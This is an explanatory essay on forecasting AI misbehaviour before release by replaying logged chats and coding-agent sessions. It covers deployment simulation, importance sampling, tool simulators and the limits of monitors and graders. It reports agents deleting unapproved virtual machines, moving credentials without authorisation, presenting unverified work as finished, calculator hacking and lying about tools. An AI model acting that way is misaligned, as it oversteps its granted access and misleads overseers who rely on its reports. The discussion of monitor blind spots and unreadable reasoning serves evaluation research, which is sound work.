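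The researchers later had GPT-5.1 continue older conversations and ran their automated audit on the responses. The audit found the behaviour, so it would have alerted OpenAI before the release. This result is the strongest argument for resampling with a new model instead of only studying old logs. The old conversations supply only the requests, so the new model can show a fault that the old logs don't contain. However, the researchers ran the test after the fact, and the behaviour was common. Williams and colleagues describe the result as limited evidence that the audit would catch other behaviours.

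The study's worst forecast was for the same behaviour, calculator hacking, in GPT-5.4. The simulation gave a rate of 1.7 per 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Calculator hacking became three times as common as it had been in GPT-5.2, although the forecast implied that it would almost disappear.

Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between their test setting and the live product, rather than to changes in what users asked. They suspect the software that generated the responses, which differed from ChatGPT's, and say they have since dealt with the problem. They also concede that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the current method. Forecasts that are usually close but occasionally wrong by a factor of 20 are hard to act on, because a developer can't tell in advance which ones will be far off.

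The miss is relevant because OpenAI was using its pilot forecasts in March mainly to check for serious regressions. It concluded that GPT-5.4 was unlikely to bring very significant increases in harmful or misaligned behaviour. Of the 20 rates that Williams and colleagues later measured, four rose by a factor of at least 2.5: extremism, lying about tools, calculator hacking and emotional reliance. All four remained rare, and the most common, lying about tools, appeared in only about 2 responses per 1,000.

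### What the graders can measure

Every rate in the study is based on the responses flagged by a grader, GPT-5 Thinking, which judged the last response in each conversation against a written description of the category. Using the same grader before and after release makes the comparison fair, but it also hides errors the grader makes in both sets of conversations. If the grader misses half of all lies about tools in both sets, the forecast can match the measured outcome even though both are half the true rate.

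False alarms are a particular problem for rare behaviours. Suppose a model misbehaves in 4 of every 100,000 responses, and the grader wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000. The grader will flag about ten harmless responses for every four bad ones, so the measured rate will mostly reflect its mistakes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) acknowledges that its labels may be imprecise for uncommon behaviours and that the grader for fabricated facts is known to raise more false alarms than others. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) adds that removing personal details from the conversations may lead the grader to see fabrication where there was none. The fabricated-facts category also determined which way the average fell in the test of the first hypothesis.

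OpenAI has measured how much a related grader misses. The GPT-5.5 card describes a monitor that rates misbehaviour in the company's internal coding sessions from 0 to 4. OpenAI ran it ten times on each of 21 real sessions that people had rated 3, and it gave at least a 3 in 97.6% of the runs. On 63 borderline sessions, it did so 69% of the time.

To test the monitor on unfamiliar misbehaviour, researchers removed the description of the relevant category from its instructions. It still rated 95% of the serious cases 2 or higher, but fewer than half received a 3. OpenAI staff mainly review sessions rated 3 or 4, so they might never see a new kind of serious misbehaviour that the monitor rated 2, although OpenAI was adding steps to escalate unusual low-rated cases.

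For the deception categories, the grader also reads the model's written reasoning, the text it produces before it answers. Some categories require it. For example, a response counts as a fabricated fact only if the model's reasoning indicates that the claim is false. If a later model made up facts just as often but its reasoning no longer showed this, the measured rate would fall to zero. Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less legibly, skip important steps or learn to hide what they intend.

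Another test, on older public chats, withheld the reasoning from the grader. The mean error for the deception categories rose from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.115). Withholding the reasoning may matter little for some categories and a lot for others, which an average wouldn't show.

Newer models show early signs of the problem. OpenAI found that a monitor reading only the model's reasoning did about as well overall on GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, as on GPT-5.5, but did worse when the model had broken tools or impossible coding tasks. In the failures OpenAI reviewed, GPT-5.6 Sol often treated the broken tool as a temporary fault, or planned in its reasoning to be open about it, and then presented unverified work as finished. GPT-5.5 had more often written in its reasoning that it would answer as though the changes had been made. The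 graders in deployment simulation also see the final response, so they could still catch such a claim, but they would have to do so without an admission in the reasoning.

### Forecasts for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

OpenAI published forecasts for GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, two days after the research team first looked at the GPT-5.4 results. In the system card, OpenAI calls the method "still experimental" and warns that its biases are sometimes significant. For ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI forecast that some kinds of misalignment would be more common in GPT-5.5 than in GPT-5.4 and others less common.

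The card that followed contains no fair check of those forecasts against GPT-5.5's real use. In July, OpenAI wrote that it had changed the simulation so much that GPT-5.5's real rates were no longer comparable with the April estimates, and that it would prioritize making such checks possible in future. Without this check, the fifth step of the method is missing, and the published rates are test scores rather than verified forecasts.

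In April, OpenAI estimated that about 56 of every 100,000 GPT-5.5 responses would break its harassment policy. In July, it estimated 8.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the July card forecasts about as much disallowed content from GPT-5.6 Sol as from GPT-5.5 on average and doesn't list harassment among the significant changes, so most of the apparent sixfold improvement probably comes from changes in how OpenAI measured the rate.

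To avoid this problem, the GPT-5.6 card compares two simulations, in which GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each continue conversations from GPT-5.5, and reports the difference. The comparison forecast a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses, and a fall of roughly 40% in harmful responses about mental health. It also forecast about 30% fewer false claims of finished work, and the simulation contained no calculator hacking. OpenAI counted a change as significant if its p-value was below 0.1 and did not correct for the number of categories it tested, so up to one in ten unchanged categories could appear significant by chance.

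The card also gives median errors of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misalignment. These are lower than the earlier study's errors, but they come from an easier test. OpenAI had GPT-5.5 continue its own conversations and compared the result with GPT-5.5's real rates, or r_c(5.5 → 5.5) with r_c(5.5). This shows how faithfully the simulation reproduces a model already in use. A forecast also has to account for the conversations users will have with a model they haven't used yet.

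For coding agents, OpenAI resampled sessions from its own staff, using a language model to supply the tool responses. The simulation indicated that GPT-5.6 Sol would take more actions rated level 3 than GPT-5.5. The card defines this level as behaviour that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. In one real session, a user allowed GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three named virtual machines. When the model couldn't find them, it chose three others without asking, shut down programs that were running on them and deleted working files. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on one of them might be lost.

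When OpenAI monitored its staff's real sessions with GPT-5.6 Sol, it saw increases "of similar magnitude" to those in the simulation. This result is the closest these system cards come to a checked forecast for agents, and it concerns the kind of action a developer would most want to predict. But the check is loose, because some of the resampled sessions came from an unfinished version of GPT-5.6 Sol itself, so the simulation didn't depend only on how people had used the older model. The sessions also came from OpenAI staff, often with the model set to its highest levels of reasoning effort, and the company cautions against treating the results as a direct measure of safety for outside users.

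## What can a recording say once the new model acts differently?

A trace records how tools and people responded to the logging model's actions. When the candidate on the build server asks to list a third directory, the trace contains no response to that request. After the point of divergence, nobody knows what the tools would have returned or what the developer would have typed next. The developer might say thanks after seeing the cache disappear, but might tell the agent to stop if it were still searching. Even the recorded responses may no longer apply. If the candidate moves some files first, the recorded response to the delete command describes a disk in a different state.

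*Counterfactual* questions are about what would have happened under a different choice. In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012) studied them in the system that places ads on Bing, Microsoft's search engine. They wanted to use old data to estimate how many clicks the ads would have received if a different model had scored them.

For some systems, researchers can answer such a question directly by replay. To test a new image classifier, a researcher runs it on stored, labelled images and counts the errors, because the labels stay the same whatever the classifier outputs. More generally, Bottou and colleagues say that replay works if the researcher knows every causal step between the part that changes and the result being measured. In advertising, one of those steps is the user's decision to click, which no one can compute. An agent's session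 has many steps like this, because every tool that reads the outside world and every reply from the user adds one.

### What random choices in the log make possible

Replay can still work when the new model's actions differ from the log, if the logging system made its choices at random. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) showed this with visits to Yahoo's front page. Each log entry held information about the visitor, the article displayed, and whether the visitor clicked on it. For each visit, the method runs the new algorithm to see which article it would have shown. It keeps the visit if that article matches the one in the log and discards it otherwise. The new algorithm's estimated click rate is the share of kept visits with a click.

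This estimate is unbiased because the logging system picked each article with equal probability. With K articles, the new algorithm's choice matches the logged one with probability 1/K whoever the visitor is, so the kept visits are a random sample of all visits. If the logging system had shown sports stories only to sports fans, a new algorithm that showed sports stories to everyone would match the log only on visits by fans, and its estimated click rate would be far too high.

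Agent logs break the conditions that Li and colleagues used in their proof.

| Condition | What happens in an agent's log |
|---|---|
| The logging system picks every option with equal probability. | The logging model mostly picks the action it rates highest. |
| There is a fixed set of K options. | A command can be almost any text. |
| Each event is independent of the others. | Each step depends on what the agent did before. |

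The first condition is the easiest to relax. Li and colleagues note that their method also works when the random choices are not equally likely, if it discards more data. Treating a whole session as one event would make the events independent again, but each option would then be an entire sequence of actions. Even if an agent had only two commands to choose from at each step and chose by tossing a coin, a candidate would match all 50 steps of a session in only about one trace in 10¹⁵.

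Real agents are much more predictable than a coin, so a candidate will match the log more often than that. Suppose it matches the recorded action 95% of the time at every step. The share of 50-step traces that it matches from beginning to end is

0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.077,

or 7.7%. At 200 steps, the share falls to about one trace in 28,500.

The remaining traces also provide little evidence about the candidate's overall safety. Suppose it misbehaves in 1% of the sessions that match throughout. The log doesn't show what the candidate would do in the other 92.3% of sessions, so its overall misbehavior rate could be anywhere from about 0.08% to 92.4%. The matching sessions are also the least useful for finding new faults, because in them the candidate does only what the logging model already did.

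### Weighting the traces instead of discarding them

*Importance sampling* uses the whole log. It gives more weight to traces that the candidate would produce more often than the logging model did, and less weight to the others. This is a form of *off-policy evaluation*, which means estimating how one decision-maker would perform from data that another one produced. For a trace with T steps, the weight is

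w = [π_new(a₁ | h₁) / π_log(a₁ | h₁)] × … × [π_new(a_T | h_T) / π_log(a_T | h_T)].

Here aₜ is the recorded action at step t, and hₜ is everything the agent had seen by then. π_log is the probability that the logging model would take that action in that situation, and π_new is the candidate's probability. If y is 1 for a trace with misbehaviour and 0 for one without, the estimated rate over n traces is

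rate ≈ (w₁y₁ + … + wₙyₙ) / n.

The formula has no terms for the tools or the user because their probabilities cancel. They would respond the same way to either model given the same situation and action, so the same probabilities appear in the numerator and denominator. The researcher therefore doesn't need to know how the build server works, which makes the method attractive for agents.

However, the logging model must have had some chance of taking every action that the candidate might take. If it never opened the third directory, no weight can recover what the candidate would have found there. Bottou and colleagues conclude that researchers have to build random choices into the system when they collect the data. Researchers also have to know how likely the logging model was to take each action, which the log may not contain. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation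 of LLM Agents* (2026) treats these probabilities as unknown and instead trains a model of the environment to simulate the candidate's sessions.

Even when every probability is known, long traces cause trouble because the weight is a product. Suppose that at each step the logging model chooses between two actions and takes the rarer one 10% of the time, while the candidate takes it 19.5% of the time. The weight for that step is 1.95 when the rarer action appears in the trace and about 0.89 when the other one does. These weights average 1, as they should. Their *second moment*, the average of their squares, is

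0.1 × 1.95² + 0.9 × 0.894² ≈ 1.1.

A value of 1 would mean that the two models behave identically, so 1.1 is a modest difference. If it is the same at every step, whatever came before, the second moment for a 50-step trace is

1.1⁵⁰ ≈ 117.

A common rule of thumb is to divide the number of traces by this figure to estimate how many unweighted traces would be equally informative. OpenAI's experiment with coding agents used roughly 120,000 sessions from its staff. If a log of that size had these weights, it would be about as informative as 1,000 sessions recorded from the candidate itself, and a fault that appears in one session in 1,000 would be hard to measure. Matching the information in 120,000 sessions from the candidate would take about 14 million recorded sessions.

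*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) named this problem after the horizon, or length, of a trace. One remedy is to weight each event using only the choices that led up to it. For a harmful deletion at step 10, the second moment would be 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, so early harms are much easier to estimate than late ones. But Liu, Bacon and Brunskill proved in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (2019) that this step-by-step weighting doesn't always reduce the variance of the overall estimate.

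*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* proposes weighting situations by how often each decision-maker reaches them, which avoids the long product. This suits a system that returns to the same situations many times. A coding agent's situation includes the conversation so far and the contents of a disk, so two sessions are unlikely to reach the same one.

Bottou and colleagues recommend dropping the samples with the largest weights, then calculating how much they could have changed the result. This gave them consistent estimates for advertising. A safety team, though, most needs to keep the traces with very large weights, because in those traces the logging model did something that it rarely does and the candidate does often.

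### How soon real agents diverge

The 95% match rate per step was only an assumption. Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Replay Gap*, measured how quickly one coding agent departs from another's recording. The experiment used two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems from real software projects. One model worked on a problem until it finished or ran out of steps. Gonuguntla then rebuilt the workspace as it stood 30% or 70% of the way through and let the other model continue from there. As a control, the original model also continued from each point.

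The results for the earlier takeover point were as follows.

| Original model | Model that continues | First action differs from the recording | Recorded steps matched before the first difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B (control) | 35.2% | 27.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B | 73.9% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-14B (control) | 5.6% | 73.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-4B | 76.7% | 8.0% |

About three-quarters of the replacements immediately took a different action. At the later takeover point, they matched 34% and 39% of the remaining recorded steps, probably because less of the work was still undecided. Changing the model does not explain all of the divergence. In the control runs, Qwen3-4B diverged from its own recording more than 90% of the time, although Gonuguntla had set it to always choose the most likely output.

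These figures overstate how often the difference matters, because the comparison counts any change in a command's text. Two agents that list the same directory with different display options would count as diverging. The experiment is also a small pilot, with 30 problems in each set of runs. Its agents were weak, solving at most 3% of the problems in their original runs, and stronger models might agree with one another more often.

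Gonuguntla also tested a shortcut that avoids running the new model from the takeover point. It predicts the result from a separate recording of the new model working on the same problem from the beginning. The shortcut was right in 97% to 100% of cases, but only because nearly every attempt failed. It predicted failure for all three replacements that solved their problem, and success for two that didn't. Predicting failure every time would have got two of these five cases right, though five cases are too few to establish an error rate.

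Importance sampling would work poorly on such data. Gonuguntla points out that the model that produced the logs gives almost no probability to most of the commands a new model might write. With so little overlap, nearly all the recorded traces get a weight close to zero, and the estimate misses most of what the new model would do.

A snapshot avoids this problem by letting the researcher try the new action. The saved state contains the third directory, so nobody has to guess what was in it. In one version of this procedure, the researcher saves the full state at a decision point and runs the session from there twice, once with the original action and once with a replacement, with the same model finishing both runs. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) proves that the difference in success, averaged over many decision points, is the true effect of the choice. The proof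 assumes that the replay restores the state faithfully, including that of any outside service, and that the original choice didn't depend on anything hidden from the agent.

### Replaying one response at a time

Deployment simulation avoids the long product of weights by changing only one response. The candidate model writes that response, so the researchers don't need to reweight anything the logging model did. If the response is plain text, the grader can score it directly, with no unknown steps in between, and the test resembles running a new classifier on stored images. The method also doesn't require the logging model to have made random choices.

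In return, the candidate inherits the logging model's earlier choices, such as which directories to list first. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found in *Inherited Goal Drift* that inheriting such choices can change a model's behaviour considerably. In their main experiment, an agent managing a simulated investment fund was told to maximise profit, while messages during the task pressed it to favour companies with low emissions. GPT-4o-mini, an older model, drifted from its instructions. The newer models followed theirs almost perfectly for 30 steps when they worked alone.

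The researchers then had the newer models take over a session in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift over the next ten steps, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to the profit goal. A safety team that tested Gemini only on that session would have found a fault that didn't appear when the model worked alone.

The opposite mistake is also possible. If the logging model had already checked which files were in use, a careless candidate could act safely on the information it inherited. Menon and colleagues chose a session because it showed drift, so their results show that the effect exists but not how common it is in ordinary logs. Their preliminary tests in a simulated emergency room suggest that the size of the effect depends heavily on the task.

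Replaying one response also misses failures that build up over many of the candidate's own steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes *self-conditioning*, in which a model makes more errors when its context contains its own earlier ones. On a simple task that didn't depend on old turns, one model stayed accurate for longer when the researchers removed those turns from its context. Prompting models to check their own work did not fully solve the problem.

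Agents can also follow their instructions less closely over long sessions. *Technical Report* (2025), an earlier evaluation of goal drift, had agents pursue a temporary goal before returning to their main one. All of them drifted more when the temporary phase was longer. A developer can cut a trace near the end of a long session, but that prefix contains the logging model's mistakes and habits rather than the new model's.

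In chat, the loss may be small. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement in early experiments that simulated several turns. They gave no figures, but the result is plausible. Many of their categories, such as harassment or an invented fact, can appear in a single answer, and the user's request may matter more than anything the model said several turns earlier.

That finding is weak evidence about agents. A user can ignore a bad answer in a chat, but a file that an agent deletes is missing for every later step. An agent can also make many choices in a row without hearing from the user. For this reason, OpenAI's coding experiment replayed the agent's entire final turn, which could include many tool calls, instead of a single model output. This lets errors build up within the turn, although the candidate may diverge from the recording at its first command. The test doesn't cover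 errors that build up over several turns.

### Separating the two sources of error

A forecast from replayed conversations can be wrong because the prefixes differ from those the new model will receive, or because the test setting differs from the real product. Williams and colleagues separated these two sources of error after OpenAI released GPT-5.4, when they could collect real users' conversations with it. They had GPT-5.4 continue both these conversations and the older ones from GPT-5.2 in the same test setting.

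| Rates compared | What differs | Name of the error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 on its own prefixes, and GPT-5.4 in real use | The test setting | Environment error |
| GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.2's prefixes, and GPT-5.4 on its own | The prefixes | Prefix error |
| GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.2's prefixes, and GPT-5.4 in real use | Both | Full forecast error |

In the notation introduced earlier, the full error is the product of the other two:

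r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)].

If the old prefixes double the measured rate and the test setting halves it, the two errors cancel and the forecast is exactly right. An accurate forecast therefore doesn't prove that the simulation was realistic.

The largest errors came mainly from the test environment. Williams and colleagues calculate that with a perfect test environment, the worst error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so the test environment must account for a factor of at least eight of that error.

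OpenAI calls this good news because it expects improving the test setting to be easier than predicting how users will change. That is reasonable if the fault is, as the researchers suspect, a mismatch in the software that generated the responses, but it is less reassuring for tools that depend on a changing outside world.

The prefix error also includes any harm from inheriting earlier choices, because GPT-5.2's prefixes contain its own earlier answers as well as its users' requests. In these chats, the inherited answers and the requests together never changed a rate by more than a factor of about 2.5, although their effects may have partly cancelled out. Williams and colleagues think that using only the most recent conversations might reduce the prefix error further.

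But this result concerns two closely related models in the same chat product. Williams and colleagues warn that it may not hold if a new model can do much more than the last. For example, if an agent gained access to a company's cloud servers for the first time, its users would make requests that no earlier log contained.

OpenAI has published a check of the environment error for coding agents. GPT-5.4 continued its own sessions with OpenAI's staff, using simulated tool responses, and misbehaved at rates roughly within the margin of error of the real ones. Because GPT-5.4 had also produced the earlier part of each session, the check doesn't measure how an agent behaves when it continues another model's work. To measure that, OpenAI would have to wait until its staff had used GPT-5.5, then have GPT-5.5 continue both its own sessions and GPT-5.4's in the same test setting.

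## How can tool responses that were never recorded be supplied?

When the candidate on the build server asks to list a third directory, the test software can end the run, return an error, reuse a response from the log, run the command on a restored copy of the disk, or pass the request to a read-only live service. It can also use a *tool simulator*, a language model that writes the response the command would probably have returned.

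However the response is supplied, the new trace already contains the agent's command, so a grader can judge it. A command to erase the whole disk is alarming even if it is never executed. But the response affects what the agent does next, so a poor response can hide unsafe behaviour or provoke behaviour that would not otherwise have occurred.

| Option | What it can hide | What it can invent |
|---|---|---|
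| Stop the run | Everything after the first new command | Nothing, although a careful search may look suspicious when cut short |
| Return an error | Harm that requires the command to work | Risky attempts to get around a fault that never existed |
| Reuse the nearest recorded response | Harm that depends on how the two requests differ | Mistakes based on false information |
| Run the command in a restored snapshot | Harm to anything outside the snapshot | Damage that the real permissions would have prevented |
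| Query a live service read-only | Whatever the agent would do after a successful change | Attempts to get around a refusal that only the test imposes |
| Have a language model write the response | Reactions to obstacles that the model leaves out | Reactions to hazards that the model makes up |

### Stopping, returning an error or reusing a response

Stopping the run adds no false information, but it leaves little to test. In Gonuguntla's experiment, it would have ended about three-quarters of the replacement models' runs at the first command. The team could ask the candidate what it would have done next, but its answer may not predict its behaviour. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) reports that agents often recognise a risk when asked about it directly, yet fail to act on that knowledge during a task.

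Returning an error for unrecorded calls keeps the run going but treats candidate models unequally. A candidate that repeats the old model's commands gets normal responses, while one that checks an extra directory before deleting anything gets an error. Unexpected tool failures often provoke misbehaviour, so the more cautious model could get the worse score. An agent might also give up after several errors, before reaching the step where it would have done harm.

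One option is to return a stored response, which at least looks normal. *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (2025) describes a safety test with 53 general-purpose tools. The test software loads data stored for each task and selects a response by matching the agent's query. This can work if the designers have prepared data for the requests an agent is likely to make, but a log of one session contains only what the recorded model asked for.

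On the build server, the closest recorded match for a listing of the third directory may be the listing of the second, which holds the cache. The candidate could conclude that the third directory is more cache and delete it, and a grader would blame it for trusting a false listing. Recorded responses also don't reflect anything the candidate has changed. If the candidate deletes a file and lists the directory again, the recorded listing still shows the file, and the candidate might try a more forceful command.

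### Running the command

A restored snapshot gives real responses to tool calls that use the files it contains. But as described earlier, it may have problems such as missing programs or the wrong permissions. Commands that need the network fail in an isolated container, so the team still has to find responses for those.

A live service can supply some of the missing responses, but its data may have changed since the original session. Restricting the agent to read-only access also doesn't stop it from leaking information. To fetch a web page, an agent sends an address to someone else's server. If it has copied a password from a configuration file into that address, the server's owner receives the password. A search query can reveal the name of an unannounced product in the same way. Opening some links also changes something, such as cancelling a subscription. A safe test therefore has to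 control where requests go and what they contain, as well as block changes.

A read-only service refuses any change the agent tries to make. Testers can still see the attempt, but the real service might have allowed the change. To see what the agent would do after a successful change, they have to make up a success response.

### Letting a language model write the response

Ruan and colleagues introduced this approach to safety testing in 2024 with ToolEmu. When the agent calls a tool, GPT-4 reads the call and writes what the tool might have returned. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), ToolEmu covers 311 tools in 144 test cases and takes about 15 minutes, compared with about eight hours for a real sandbox, an isolated environment with working tools. People judged 68.8% of the failures it identified to be real risks, but this figure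 doesn't measure how many failures the test missed.

ToolEmu is designed to find failures rather than to measure how common they are. Its instructions are harmless but leave out important details, according to *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025), which uses ToolEmu to test whether agents know when to quit. An adversarial version of the simulator also sets up situations that make failure more likely.

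*SafeAgent* (2025) gives its adversarial simulator a description of the task's risk. When an agent opens a file called manuscript.txt, the simulator has to fill it with private content. If the agent then publishes the file, the test has found a real weakness, but in a situation the simulator created. *SafeSearch* (2025), a test of search agents that also relies on simulation, warns against reading its results as failure rates in deployment.

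Other simulators make the agent's task too easy. *Delegated Misalignment* (2026) uses simulated tools that respond as if every call had succeeded, to test whether an agent is willing to act on a harmful request. This is a sensible way to measure willingness, but it removes the refusals and faults that might have stopped the agent or led it to try something worse. A simulator used for forecasting has to produce ordinary successes and failures about as often as the real tools would.

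### OpenAI's simulator for coding sessions

Williams and colleagues tried to build such a simulator for Codex. They used roughly 120,000 sessions from OpenAI staff, sampled uniformly from those with the full state of the code available. Requiring the full state may have favoured work inside a code repository over work on remote systems, where a simulator has to make up more of the tool responses.

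GPT-5.4 had produced the original sessions. GPT-5.5, the candidate model, replayed the final turn of each one, and GPT-5.4 simulated the tool responses with four aids.

The first was the original trace. If the candidate repeats a recorded command, the simulator can return the recorded response, and for a similar command it can adapt a recorded response. The trace also lets the simulator reproduce temporary faults, such as a lost connection. Williams and colleagues say the trace is less useful when the candidate takes a very different path.

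The trace could also lead the simulator to steer the candidate towards repeating the logging model's actions. The simulator can see in the trace that the logging model deleted the cache and that the session then ended normally. If the candidate asks for the contents of a third directory that the trace never mentions, the simulator might well return an empty listing. The candidate would then have nothing else to delete or protect, and would probably go back to the cache. A reckless candidate and a careful one would both look like the logging model. The study doesn't measure how often this happens.

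The second aid was a container with the code as it stood at the time, including untracked files. If a command didn't need the network or other outside state, the simulator could run it there and return the actual result instead of one generated by the language model.

The third aid was a searchable database of tool calls and responses from other conversations. The simulator can use it to see what a given tool's output typically looks like, including its layout and error messages. But it can't look up what the tool would have returned in this session, so the database may make a wrong response more convincing.

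Finally, the simulator had read-only access to network services and to connectors, which link the agent to other applications, so it could work out what a network call would probably have returned.

To measure realism, Williams and colleagues gave a judge, also based on GPT-5.4, the shared prefix and two versions of the final turn, one real and one simulated, in random order. The judge had to pick the real one. If it couldn't tell them apart, it would choose the simulated version half the time. It chose the simulated version in 11.6% of comparisons without the aids and in 49.5% with all four. They also tested the aids separately and report that each one raised this rate on its own and that the gains appeared to add up.

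AI agents tuned the prompts for the simulator and the judge over eight rounds, alternating between making the simulator more convincing and making the judge better at detecting it.

### What a score near 50% shows

The result shows that the simulated runs no longer had obvious faults that this judge could use to identify them. The score is more impressive because the judge was comparing GPT-5.4's work with GPT-5.5's, so differences in the models' habits could have revealed which run was simulated even if the tool responses were perfect.

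But the same model wrote the tool responses and judged them, so it may have missed flaws in its own responses. OpenAI's system cards for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 report similar tests, and the GPT-5.6 tests used a newer judge.

| Published | Candidate | Judge | Simulated run chosen as real |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 | 47.5% |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 | 49.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol | 42% |

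The April figure follows from OpenAI's statement that the judge chose the original run 52.5% of the time. The April card mentions only two of the aids, the original trace and the state of the code. In July, OpenAI listed all four, but the judge chose the original run 58% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol may be better at spotting simulations, or its sessions may be harder to simulate. The published results don't show which, because the judge and the candidate both changed.

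An average score is also a blunt instrument for studying rare events. Suppose that 1% of simulated runs contained a glaring error, that the judge always caught it, and that it guessed on all the others. It would then choose the simulated run in

0.99 × 50% = 49.5%

of comparisons, which is exactly the published figure. In 120,000 sessions, that would be 1,200 runs with glaring errors. OpenAI's forecast for serious misbehaviour in GPT-5.5, rated 3 on its severity scale, was 0.01%, or about 12 runs in a sample of that size. The realism test could therefore come out almost perfect even if faulty simulations were a hundred times as common as the behaviour that OpenAI most wanted to count.

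The judge can't check the facts either, because it reads only two pieces of text and has no access to the cloud account or database that the agent was using. Suppose the candidate tries to delete a colleague's files, and the real server would have refused because the agent lacked permission. If the simulator reports that the deletion succeeded, nothing in the text looks wrong, and the grader may record a deletion that could never have happened. The test also doesn't show whether the candidate would have accepted the refusal or searched for a way around it, which may be the more important question.

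A simulator can hide unsafe behaviour if it grants access that the real system refused. In a session described in the GPT-5.6 card, a job on a remote machine couldn't read its files in the cloud, and the user had asked GPT-5.6 Sol to keep the work running. The model searched hidden stores of login credentials, copied an access token and other files to the machine, and restarted the job, though nobody had authorised it to move credentials. If a simulator had reported that the files opened normally, the model would have had no reason to look for credentials, and the run would have seemed safe.

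A container often can't reproduce the most serious actions. Besides the cloud deletions mentioned earlier, OpenAI's examples of level 3 behaviour include uploading sensitive data to unapproved services. Both involve systems outside the code repository, where the simulator has to rely on old responses, read-only access or guesses. The agent's command still shows an attempt, but earlier responses can affect whether the agent makes one.

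Comparing rates of misbehaviour is a better check than comparing how sessions look. But the close match OpenAI found, described earlier, came from GPT-5.4 continuing its own sessions. The original trace should help the simulator most in that case, because a model is more likely to repeat its own commands than another model's. The simulator may be less accurate for a candidate that behaves differently, which is the kind a developer most needs to understand.

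### How often simulated tools differ from real ones

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) measured whether language models can correctly predict the consequences of a tool call. Each of seven models received the tool's code, the complete state before the call and the call itself, and had to write the tool's response and list every change to the stored data. The researchers then ran the code and compared its results with the models' answers. The benchmark has 400 calls in 167 artificial environments, such as a system for managing investment funds.

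GPT-5.4, the model that OpenAI used as its simulator, had the following results.

| Type of call | Number of calls | Stored data exactly right | Response text exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should fail | 20 | 100% | 90% |
| Succeeds and changes nothing | 80 | 100% | 66% |
| Makes 1 or 2 changes | 50 | 40% | 80% |
| Makes 3 to 6 changes | 200 | 17.5% | 75% |
| Makes 7 to 12 changes | 50 | 26% | 74% |

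When a tool call should have changed stored data, GPT-5.4 wrote the exact response 227 times out of 300 but updated the data correctly only 68 times. In at least 159 cases, the response was exactly right but the data was wrong. An agent would not notice the error until a later command depended on the missing change, and a judge comparing transcripts might never notice it. The other six models were no better at updating the data, and the best of them got 23% of these calls right. The models often left out side effects of the main action.

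These results don't give an error rate for OpenAI's simulator, which could run many commands in a container instead of predicting their effects. Liu and colleagues turned off the models' reasoning modes in the main comparison and required exact matches, even for values such as timestamps that a model can't know without running the code. In other ways their test was easier than a replay. A simulator for a remote service usually has neither the service's code nor its full data. Its early mistakes also carry over into later responses, whereas *EnvSimBench* started every call from the correct state.

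The first row of the table is relevant to the blocked deletion. When GPT-5.4 was given the rule that blocked a call, it never changed the data, and it reproduced the exact error message in 18 of 20 cases. So a simulator may handle permissions well if it can read them. The danger is greater when the permissions are on a server that nobody recorded.

Simulators can also reject requests that the real tool would accept. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compares simulated tools for personal applications with the real ones. For a fair comparison, the researchers inferred the real tool's state from each trace and gave the simulated tool the same state. A plain baseline simulator scored only 53.3% on F1, a measure that falls when a classifier raises false alarms or misses cases. It often rejected valid but complicated requests because of made-up restrictions, and it returned generic error messages instead of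 the service's own. In a safety test, these false refusals could stop an agent before it did any damage or lead it to try a workaround.

The improved version in *MCP-Persona* also simulates each tool with program code, and its responses scored roughly three times as high on two measures of text similarity to the real ones. Training a model specifically to simulate tools has helped less so far. Liu and colleagues trained a small model that got the stored data right in 45.3% of all 400 calls, compared with 42.3% for the best general model. It still almost always failed when a call made five or more changes.

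Some published accuracy figures are weak evidence of how well a simulator imitates real tools. *SynthTools* (2025) reports that 86% of its simulator's results were correct, but the tools were artificial and another language model judged the results. Such a check can show that a response fits the tool's description, but it can't compare the response with a real tool's output because no real tool exists.

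Tool-call mistakes do the most harm when they produce no error message. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) changed one argument in an agent's first tool call to a wrong but valid value, and compared the outcome with an unaltered run of the same task. Across 1,085 pairs of runs, the error rate rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. When the altered call ran without an error message, the rate rose by 44.7 percentage points. The agents in those runs had no warning that the information they received came from the wrong query, and they would have no warning of a false response from a simulator either.

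A panel of language-model judges measured an overall rise of 2.5 points on the same pairs, while a program that checked the actual calls and data measured a rise of 22. The judges were scoring the agents' work rather than realism, but the gap is a reason to doubt that a model reading a transcript will notice when a tool response is wrong.

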